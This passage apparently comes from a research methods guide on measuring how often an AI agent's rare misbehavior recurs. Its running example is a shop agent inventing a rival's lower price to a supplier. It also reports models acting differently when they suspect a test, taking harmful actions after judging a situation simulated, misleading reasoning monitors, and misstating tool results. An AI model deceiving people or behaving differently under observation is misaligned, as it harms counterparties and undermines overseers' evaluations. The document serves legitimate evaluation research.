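Equal turn limits don't guarantee equal opportunities to show the behavior either. In the simulated scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, the 200-turn limit applied to the model running the simulation rather than the model being tested. Among runs that reached the limit, Mythos 5 typically took 196 turns and GPT-6 Astra 146. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs filled the context window before reaching the limit, so its measured rates may be too low.

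### Rules, human readers and model graders

A rule that a program can apply is the cheapest grader, and it works well when the behavior leaves a definite trace, such as a payment or an uploaded package. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on grading agents that handle transactions, describes a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the intended one. This comparison doesn't rely on a model's judgment, but it can't show where a run went wrong. It also can't detect a lie to a supplier, because the lie doesn't change the database. Searching emails for "competing offer" would miss a lie worded as "we can get these for less elsewhere" and would flag truthful emails that use the phrase. In the shop, a rule is more useful for finding every email to a supplier, which a person or model then grades.

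Human graders also disagree with each other. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students marked 931 runs of phone agents as successes or failures, with two to four grading each run. Pairs of graders agreed 88.4% of the time on average.

Raw agreement can be misleading when the behavior is rare. Two graders who each flag 5% of continuations at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

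κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labeled errors in 42 agent runs and agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.47. A model grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average kappa of 0.54 with the same two people. It agreed with one of them 91.5% of the time and with the other 84.5%, so its apparent accuracy depended on whose labels the researchers treated as correct.

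Model graders do best on concrete questions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another benchmark for phone agents, the grader made no errors about taps and swipes but was wrong on 13 to 16% of questions such as whether the agent had summarized something correctly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model graders with the majority vote of three people on 200 cases from coding agents. The models agreed closely with the people on which files an agent had read, but struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking its actions through a long log.

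Graders agree less on vague labels. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.22 between a person and a model on whether a step involved planning, and 0.11 for "grounding", though on only 56 steps. By contrast, *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for a grader that judged specific subgoals using written notes. That result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted cases that people found ambiguous as agreement.

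Investigators can make the shop's question more concrete by asking separately whether the agent told a supplier that someone else charges less and whether anyone else in this continuation offered a lower price. A program can list every price the agent received, so the grader doesn't have to search hundreds of steps for such an offer.

*Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that one agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, a length that is difficult for both people and models. The paper introduces Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that helps users turn a vague behavior such as "cheating" into a step-by-step procedure that a model grader can apply. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a workflow in which a model reads each transcript separately against the rubric, and a later step groups the results. Separate readings work well for counting recurrences,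 because a grader that sees many continuations at once may judge them against one another. The groups are more useful in the pilot batch, where they can reveal borderline cases. Transluce also advises users to define exactly what they mean by a word like "failure" and to check how the tool interpreted it. Docent can also store the human labels that investigators need to measure the grader's mistakes.

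Grading one message at a time can help with long transcripts. When Souly and colleagues analyzed whole transcripts, their tools sometimes missed GPT-6 Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, partly because its reasoning was so unlike that of earlier models. The researchers then assessed each message and block of reasoning separately. For the shop, the grader would need the price list with each email to tell whether the email was false.

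An agent's reasoning can also mislead the grader. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. In the shop, a grader might accept the agent's argument that a rival "would surely go lower" as evidence of an offer. Investigators can grade the emails with and without the reasoning, then read the cases where the verdicts differ.

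A grader that reads summaries of the agent's reasoning could also easily mistake a refusal by the summarizing model for the agent declining to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found refusals in the summarized reasoning of 15 to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, and they think these came from the model that wrote the summaries.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

If investigators know how often a grader errs, they can correct the rate. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of continuations with the behavior that the grader flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share without it that the grader leaves unflagged. If the true rate is θ, the flagged rate p consists of correct flags and false ones:

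p = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 40 of 1,000 continuations, or 4%. The corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.88, or about 2.3%, so about 23 continuations contain the lie. The grader caught about 20 of them and also flagged about 20 honest ones, which means about half of its flags are false.

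*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that false flags matter most when the behavior is rare, because there are so many cases without it that could be wrongly flagged. In this example, lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.50 would reduce the flagged rate from 4% to about 3%, while lowering specificity from 0.98 to 0.96 would raise it to about 6%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the grader's error rates from human-labeled cases. With too few labels, the correction becomes useless. If the grader wrongly flags 2 of 100 honest continuations, its true false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The corrected rate could then be as high as 4.2%, or the formula could return a negative number. With 40 false flags in 2,000, the true false-flag rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.7%, which puts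 the corrected rate between 1.5% and 2.9%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based the specificity for one dataset on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The correction is also unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A grader with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.7 has a denominator of 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

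Some researchers set the estimated rate to zero when a grader flags less often than its false-flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever its grader flags less than 3.2%. The behavior may still occur, because graders can miss it. The grader in *Catching One in Five* caught only about a fifth of the defects. If 5% of continuations contained the lie, a grader with that catch rate and no false flags would flag none in a sample of 100 about 37% of the time.

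The grader's error rates must also apply to the continuations being graded. A grader tested on routine restocking emails will probably make more mistakes on tense negotiations, and a grader tested on one agent's runs may misread another's. The safest way to measure the error rates is to label a random sample of the same continuations.

With only 40 continuations flagged, investigators can read them all and discard the false flags. They then need to read only a sample of the other 960 to look for missed cases. If they find no lie in 200 of those, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged continuations could still contain one, so the true rate is probably between 2.0% and 3.4%.

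Anthropic puts more trust in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. The algebra supports this. If the grader errs equally often in both conditions, the false flags cancel:

p₁ − p₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) · (θ₁ − θ₂)

With the grader above, a real difference of 10 points shows up as 8.8. The cancellation fails if the change between conditions also affects how hard the emails are to grade, for instance by making the agent's claims vaguer.

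### Blind grading and the original incident

A grader who knows that a continuation comes from just before the lie may read an ambiguous email as a bluff. So investigators should shuffle the continuations from all checkpoints and conditions, and remove anything that shows where each one came from, such as run numbers.

People who check a model grader shouldn't see its verdicts first. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form showed the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases labels toward that verdict. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labeled 100 runs without seeing the grader's verdicts, using exactly the information the grader had. If they had been given more, a disagreement might have reflected the extra information instead of a grader mistake.

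The grader should also see the original run, shuffled in with the continuations, cut at the same checkpoint and shown in the same format, but it shouldn't be included in the count. If the grader doesn't flag the email that started the investigation, then the definition, the grader or both are wrong, and a low rate among the continuations is weak evidence that the behavior is rare. Anthropic's wide scan passed a similar test by finding the four known incidents again.

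The test works only if the grader's instructions don't quote the original email as an example. If they do, the grader will recognize it easily and may also favor near copies. One case is also a weak test, since a grader that catches only a fifth of lies will pass it a fifth of the time. Investigators can add rewritten versions of the lie, along with honest emails that mention a real cheaper offer, and see how many the grader gets right. Human graders should not have heard about the incident, because anyone who has will recognize the day-19 email.

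## Turning counts into estimates of how often a behavior recurs

After grading, investigators know how many continuations they sampled from each checkpoint (n) and how many of those contain the behavior (k). For example, the shop's agent lied in 31 of 100 continuations after the supplier's refusal. In another 100, it might lie in 25 or 38 by chance. A confidence interval accounts only for this chance variation at one checkpoint. For claims about the agent in general, how investigators picked the checkpoint and how many others they sampled usually matter more.

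### Intervals for one checkpoint

The usual model treats continuations as independent draws, each of which contains the lie with the same probability p. The count then follows the binomial distribution, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k continuations out of n:

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The Wald interval, which many textbooks use, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed fraction k/n. For the 2 lies in 100 runs from day 1, it extends from −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate can't be negative. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) warn that the Wald interval's probability of containing the true value varies erratically, and that the usual textbook rules for when to trust it are misleading. For small samples, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

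The Wilson interval includes every value of p for which the observed fraction would be within 1.96 standard errors of p. Writing p̂ for k/n and z for 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 of 100, the interval is about 0.6% to 7.0%, and for 31 of 100 it is about 23% to 41%. The first interval is narrower in percentage points, but its upper end is more than ten times its lower end. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the width, so 400 continuations with 124 lies would give 27% to 36%.

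Researchers disagree about whether evaluations of language models need this extra care. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends ordinary standard errors for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many evaluations are too small for this method. In its simulations with 100 questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates from 0 to 100%, and coverage is worse for rare behavior. If the agent lies in 1% of continuations, 37% of batches of 100 will contain no lie, and the Wald interval for each of those batches runs from zero to zero. Replay counts are often small and close to zero, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice suits them better.

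They also suggest a Bayesian interval, which is just as easy to compute. If every rate is equally likely at the start, then after k lies in n continuations, p has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. Investigators can use two such distributions to calculate the probability that one rate is higher than another. With 5 lies in 100 continuations from day 19 and 2 in 100 from day 1, the probability that the true rate is higher for day 19 is roughly 85%.

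### When the behavior never recurs

Suppose investigators draw 100 continuations from a checkpoint and find no lies. If the true rate of lying is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. Higher rates would make the result less likely, so about 3% is a 95% upper bound on the rate. For larger samples of n continuations with no lies, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no lies in 1,000 continuations, the bound is about 0.3%.

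Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that such a result doesn't show that the drug never causes the effect, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Likewise, if the grader in a replay misses half of all lies, the bound doubles from 3% to 6%.

This count excludes the original run because investigators chose that run for its lie. Including it, and so reporting one lie in 101 runs, would raise the expected fraction of lies from p to (np + 1)/(n + 1), where p is the true rate and n is the number of continuations. If the true rate is 0.1%, the expected fraction after 100 continuations is 1.1%, eleven times too high. A fair report would list the original lie separately from the 100 continuations, which contained no lies, and include the 3% upper bound on the rate.

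### Why incidents come from high-rate situations

Even an exact estimate from an incident's checkpoint tends to overstate how often the agent lies in comparable situations. Suppose agents get into many kinds of stand-off with suppliers, and the rate of lying, p, differs between them. A stand-off with a rate of 40% is forty times as likely to produce an incident as one with a rate of 1%, so high-rate stand-offs will be overrepresented among the incidents investigators see.

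If f(p) is the share of stand-offs with rate p, then the share among those that end in a lie is p · f(p) / E[p]. Averaging p over these shares gives the expected continuation rate at an incident's checkpoint:

E[p | B] = Σ p · p · f(p) / E[p] = E[p²] / E[p]

This equals E[p] + Var(p)/E[p], the same as the earlier formula for a run selected because it contained a lie, so there is no inflation if all stand-offs have the same rate.

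Suppose p is 0.01 in 95% of stand-offs and 0.40 in the other 5%. The average rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 3%. The average of p² is 0.0081, so the expected rate at an incident's checkpoint is 0.0081 / 0.0295, or about 27%. A developer who took this rate as typical of stand-offs would overestimate the average by a factor of about nine. No checkpoint has a rate of 27%, though. About two thirds of incidents come from the dangerous stand-offs, where the rate is 40%, and the rest come from ordinary ones, where it is 1%.

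With many incidents, investigators could in principle correct for the selection by weighting each one by 1/p, where p is its recurrence rate. In this example, that brings the average back to 3%. The result would depend most on the incidents with the lowest rates, which are the hardest to measure. Situations in which the agent never lies would also be missing, because they produce no incidents. It is safer to draw checkpoints from the logs without looking at how the runs ended.

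A wide search can also turn up behavior that almost never recurs. Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 runs and flags any of 200 kinds of odd behavior, each of which occurs in one run in 100,000. It will flag about 20 runs. Each will look remarkable, but 100 fresh runs from the same starting point will almost certainly not show the same behavior. So an incident is hard to interpret unless investigators report how many runs they searched and what they would have flagged.

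Reporting only the highest count from many replayed incidents leads to the same kind of overestimate as picking the largest jump in a run. If the true rate is 5% at each of 50 checkpoints and each gets 20 continuations, the highest count will be at least 3 of 20 in 98% of such studies and at least 4 of 20 in 55%, so a study could report a rate of "up to 20%" by chance alone.

### More prefixes or more continuations

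Suppose investigators want to estimate the average rate over all stand-offs. They take 20 stand-offs from randomly chosen logs and draw 50 continuations from each, which gives them 1,000 continuations but only 20 situations. Continuations from the same prefix tend to have similar outcomes because they share a supplier, a cash balance and 18 days of history.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prefixes:

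ρ = Var(p) / (E[p] · (1 − E[p]))

ρ is 0 if every prefix has the same rate, and 1 if the agent always lies after some prefixes and never after others. For the mix of 1% and 40% stand-offs, ρ is about 0.25.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a formula for what this costs in studies that assign whole groups of students to a teaching method. With m continuations from each prefix, the design effect is

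DE = 1 + ρ · (m − 1)

Dividing the number of continuations by the design effect gives the number of independent runs, each from its own prefix, that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.2 and 50 continuations per prefix, the design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 continuations provide about as much information as 93 independent runs. If the agent lies in 10% of the continuations, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, whereas treating all 1,000 as independent would give about 2.

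Spreading the same 1,000 continuations over more prefixes helps a great deal:

| Prefixes | Continuations from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 50 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.2 | 833 |

Adding continuations can't make up for a lack of prefixes, because the last column can't exceed the number of prefixes divided by ρ. That limit is 100 for 20 prefixes and 5 for a single prefix, so a million continuations from the day-19 checkpoint would give roughly as much information about stand-offs in general as five independent runs.

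In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for benchmarks. For a fixed total number of trials, adding tasks reduces the variance due to differences between tasks but doesn't change the variance due to randomness within tasks. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 trials each.

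In a replay, each new prefix also has a cost, because someone has to rebuild its environment. The best number of continuations per prefix is

m = √((cost of a prefix / cost of a continuation) · (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If rebuilding a stand-off costs as much as 25 continuations and ρ is 0.2, investigators should draw ten continuations from each.

The right interval also depends on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to prefixes. For the average rate over just these 20 stand-offs, all 1,000 continuations count, and the margin is under 2 points. For stand-offs in general, the margin is 6 points. Two agents could therefore differ clearly on these 20 stand-offs without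 there being good evidence that they differ on others.

Miller handles related questions with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also gives intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. This model gives each group its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and estimates both the overall rate and how widely the groups vary around it. With only 20 prefixes, it is a better choice than clustered standard errors.

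To compare two agents, investigators should run both from the same prefixes and subtract one agent's rate from the other's for each prefix, as Miller recommends for benchmark questions. Some prefixes make the behavior more likely in both agents, and subtracting removes that shared variation. If the two agents' rates vary equally across prefixes and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance in the estimated difference that comes from the choice of prefixes.

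### How much identical runs vary

The intraclass correlation ρ for lying in the shop is an assumption, but researchers have measured it for agents' success at tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran several models up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining documents. By comparison, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in practice between 0 and 0.20. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a high ρ good because it means the agent behaves consistently on each question, but it also means that repeated trials add little to an average over questions. Prefixes from a single scenario have more in common than the questions in a benchmark, so their ρ may well be lower.

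In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks ten times for each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten repeats ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Pairs of runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

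Results on single tasks vary much more than those overall scores. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.1. Over five repeats, the model's overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but in 16 of 32 scenarios it passed formal checks on some repeats and failed them on others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

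Some recent agents are much steadier. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It fully succeeded every time on 42 of them and never on 6. But by the same reasoning as the rule of three, even an agent that completes a task five times out of five could still fail it as often as 45% of the time.

How often a behavior recurs also depends on the kind of behavior. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 trying to improve scientific machine-learning models. A large gain that came mainly from choosing a stronger base model reappeared in every run, but on another problem the agent found the key insight in only two of four runs. An invented rival offer may be more like the insight, because it depends on whether the agent thinks of the idea at all.

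Lowering the temperature isn't a way to get steadier estimates. In the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, a temperature of zero never reduced the variation between repeats, but it did change the rate itself. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Miller gives a theoretical example in which lowering the temperature increases variance. In it, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Resampling can't reduce that variance, because it only averages out randomness within a question.

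Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 repeats of the benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36. When researchers pool several tasks to measure how much configurations differ, they need to remove the differences between the tasks, because a hard task would otherwise look like a bad configuration. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) subtracts each task's average first.

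### Behaviors too rare for direct sampling

If each continuation has probability p of containing a lie, investigators who sample directly see one lie per 1/p continuations on average. Once they have seen k lies, the relative error of their estimate is about 1/√k, so ten lies leave an error of roughly a third. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that direct sampling would take around a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. With 600 steps per shop run, that would be 600 million steps.

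Multilevel splitting reduces the cost by dividing a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses it for a different problem, cites work by Kahn and Harris from 1951. In the shop, the stages might be a stand-off (A₁), a note in the planning file about mentioning a cheaper rival (A₂), and the lie (B). If every lie passes through both earlier stages,

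P(B) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · P(B | A₂)

The calculation might look like this:

| Stage | Start from | Continuations | Reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1 | 500 | 20 (4%) |
| 2 | The 20 stand-offs from stage 1 | 500 | 25 (5%) |
| 3 | The 25 notes from stage 2 | 500 | 250 (50%) |

The estimate is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.50, or one in 1,000. Observing ten lies by direct sampling would take about 10,000 full runs. If the stand-offs closely resemble one another, and so do the notes, splitting gives similar precision with 1,500 runs, most of which start partway through.

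Investigators must start each stage from many entry states because the stage's probability is an average over all the ways an agent can reach it. Suppose 10% of stand-offs lead to the note 41% of the time and the rest lead to it 1% of the time, for an average of 5%. If investigators have only the incident's own path, the stand-off they restart from will be the 41% kind about four times in five. In those cases, the product becomes 0.04 × 0.41 × 0.50, or 0.8%, which is eight times too high. Taking more samples from the same path would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. The 20 stand-offs in the table would include only about two of the 41% kind, so a careful study would use more.

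The stages must also cover every way an agent can come to tell the lie. An agent can invent a rival offer without first writing a note, and the calculation above would leave out those runs. To include them, investigators can count any run that contains the lie as having reached all the earlier stages.

Choosing good stages in advance is difficult, so some versions choose them during sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one that scores each sample, sets the next threshold from the scores so far, discards the samples below it and copies the rest. The score must indicate how close an unfinished run is to the behavior.

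*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a score is seldom available for agents. An agent either deleted important data or didn't, and most runs show no sign of partial progress toward deletion. The ideal score would be the continuation rate at each point, but at the start of the run that rate is what investigators want to estimate. Training a model to predict it would require examples of the rare event.

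Liu and colleagues tested how much the score matters, using a form of splitting that never discards a whole group of unfinished responses. They start many responses with equal weights and pause them at intervals to group them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. They copy responses in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, then adjust the weights so that each group's total stays the same. At the end, they add up the weights of the responses that contain the event. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it very noisy.

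In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first, and by a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the score was uninformative for the first few words of a story. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient and gave an estimate of zero in 91% of attempts. An unbiased method can therefore give an estimate that is too low nearly every time, offset on average by a few large overestimates. The twofold gain is modest for agents, because each copy requires a snapshot of the environment.

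In importance sampling, investigators sample from a modified model that shows the behavior more often. They weight each hit by the original model's probability of writing that text divided by the modified model's. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the modified model by steering the original's activations toward harmful outputs. Yang and colleagues instead change the model's weights, and report average gains of more than 800-fold over direct sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. That test looked for the presence of particular tokens, and the largest model they studied had about 2.6 billion parameters.

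Long agent runs are harder because the weight is a product over every token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000, and a few samples can dominate the estimate. Investigators also need access to the model's internals, so outsiders studying a hosted model can't use this approach.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prefixes

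In a large deployment, a few prefixes with very high rates may cause most of the incidents, and a small sample will probably miss them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from the riskiest ones in a small sample. They study single queries and define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the behavior. This is the continuation rate of a one-query prefix.

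Let Q(n) be the rate that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that, for large n, ln(−ln Q(n)) falls roughly in a straight line as ln n rises. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and extend it to larger n. Suppose one stand-off in 100 has a rate above 1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 5%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 4.61 to 3.00, or to 0.65 times its previous value. Each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.65, so the forecast is that one stand-off in 10,000 has a rate above 14% and one in 100,000 has a rate above 28%.

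In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average.

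A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the sample. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves on open-ended prompts.

Applying the method to replays would be harder still. In most of the misuse tests, the researchers read the probability of a specific text directly from the model, but the probability of a lie that takes an agent several steps can only be estimated by sampling. The ten highest estimates are therefore partly due to luck. If 1,000 prefixes all have a true rate of 1% and each gets 100 continuations, about 18 will show a rate of 4% or more. The line would be fitted to noise, so before fitting it, investigators should draw fresh continuations from the prefixes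 with the highest counts.

### From a continuation rate to the field rate

To estimate how often the agent lies across all shop runs, investigators also need to know how often runs reach a stand-off. Suppose they take 1,000 logs at random and find a stand-off in 40. The agent lied in 12 of those 40 and in none of the other 960. These lies belong in the count, unlike the incident on day 19, because nobody chose the logs for their outcomes.

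From the logs alone, the estimated rate of lying after a stand-off is 30%, with an interval from 18% to 45%. If investigators draw ten continuations from each stand-off and find 120 lies in 400, the interval narrows to about 22% to 38%, assuming ρ = 0.2. Since 4% of runs reach a stand-off, the scenario rate is 4% × 30%, or 1.2%, plus at most 0.3% from runs without one. But the 4% has an interval of about 3% to 5.4%, which more continuations won't narrow. At this point, reading another thousand logs would improve the estimate more than drawing another thousand continuations.

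To work out the field rate, a company can estimate from its usage records how many deployed agents run shops like this one. The mix of situations can also change after the logs are written. If suppliers become less willing to give discounts and 12% of runs reach a stand-off, the share of runs with a lie after a stand-off will rise from 1.2% to 3.6%, even though the agent is no more likely to lie in any given stand-off.

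## Whether a model behaves the same in a replay as in the original run

All of these estimates assume that the agent acts in a continuation as it would have acted in the shop. Even with every file restored, that can fail for three reasons: the model may suspect a test, its history may contain text it didn't write, or the model may have changed since the run. Each can push the measured rate of lying either way:

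| Threat | How it could lower the rate | How it could raise the rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspects a test | The agent stays honest because it expects someone to grade its emails | The agent decides that the supplier isn't real, so a lie harms nobody |
| Someone altered the history, or another model wrote it | The agent disowns an earlier plan to bluff | The agent takes earlier bluffs as the way this shop does business |
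| The model has changed | The newer version had more training in honesty | The newer version pursues a low price more doggedly |

### Suspecting a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of it in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible tool result. Task-driven awareness comes from the task, for example when it is more sensitive than the tasks the model usually gets.

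Only the first is necessarily a fault in a replay. If a stand-off with a supplier looks like a test to the agent, it would also have looked like one on day 19 of the original run, so the estimated rate should include the effect of that suspicion.

To separate the two, the researchers took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code, had a model summarize the task in each, and ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. They then showed Claude models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But every model could tell real logs from scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, often by pointing to the high stakes. (All the real logs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas each model judged simulated transcripts of its own, so differences in style may have affected the results.)

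A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and pointed to Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scores how readily a model carries out seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5 did so considerably more than Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5. A model might also misbehave because it thinks researchers want to see misbehavior, as the title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes.

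Telling the agent that the shop is real only partly solves the problem. In that paper's experiments, a system prompt describing a real deployment lowered the probability that models called the situation an evaluation, but only to between 15% and 55%. Adding such a line to a replay would also make the prompt different from the one the agent had on day 19.

### Starting from real conversations

Another approach, used by Williams and colleagues, is to have a new model write the next response in randomly chosen ChatGPT conversations, which avoids the need to write scenarios. Their paper refines the misalignment categories from *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, an OpenAI post from December 2025.

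They measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

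When GPT-5.2 rewrote responses in its own real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The 5.38% is mostly people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and those conversations do look like tests.

GPT-5.2 was continuing text that it had written itself, so this comparison doesn't show how a model reacts to another model's text. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 provide some evidence on that, because they had GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would say it was being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses. The rate after release was 2.2, compared with 10.3 for GPT-5.2. Continuing GPT-5.2's conversations evidently didn't make GPT-5.4 talk about tests much more than it otherwise would.

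The forecasts were good at predicting large changes. Across three releases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. It also predicted that the rate at which the model misstated its tools' results would rise from 65 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 198 in GPT-5.4, close to the actual rate of 207.

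It did less well against the simple guess that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that guess in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. The guess was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed.

These results cover single responses in chats. An agent that runs for hundreds of steps has many more chances to notice something odd, especially if a model simulates its tools, as in the researchers' work on coding agents. If each step has a 0.1% chance of revealing the simulation, a continuation of 233 steps has a 21% chance of revealing it at some point.

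### Text that the model didn't write

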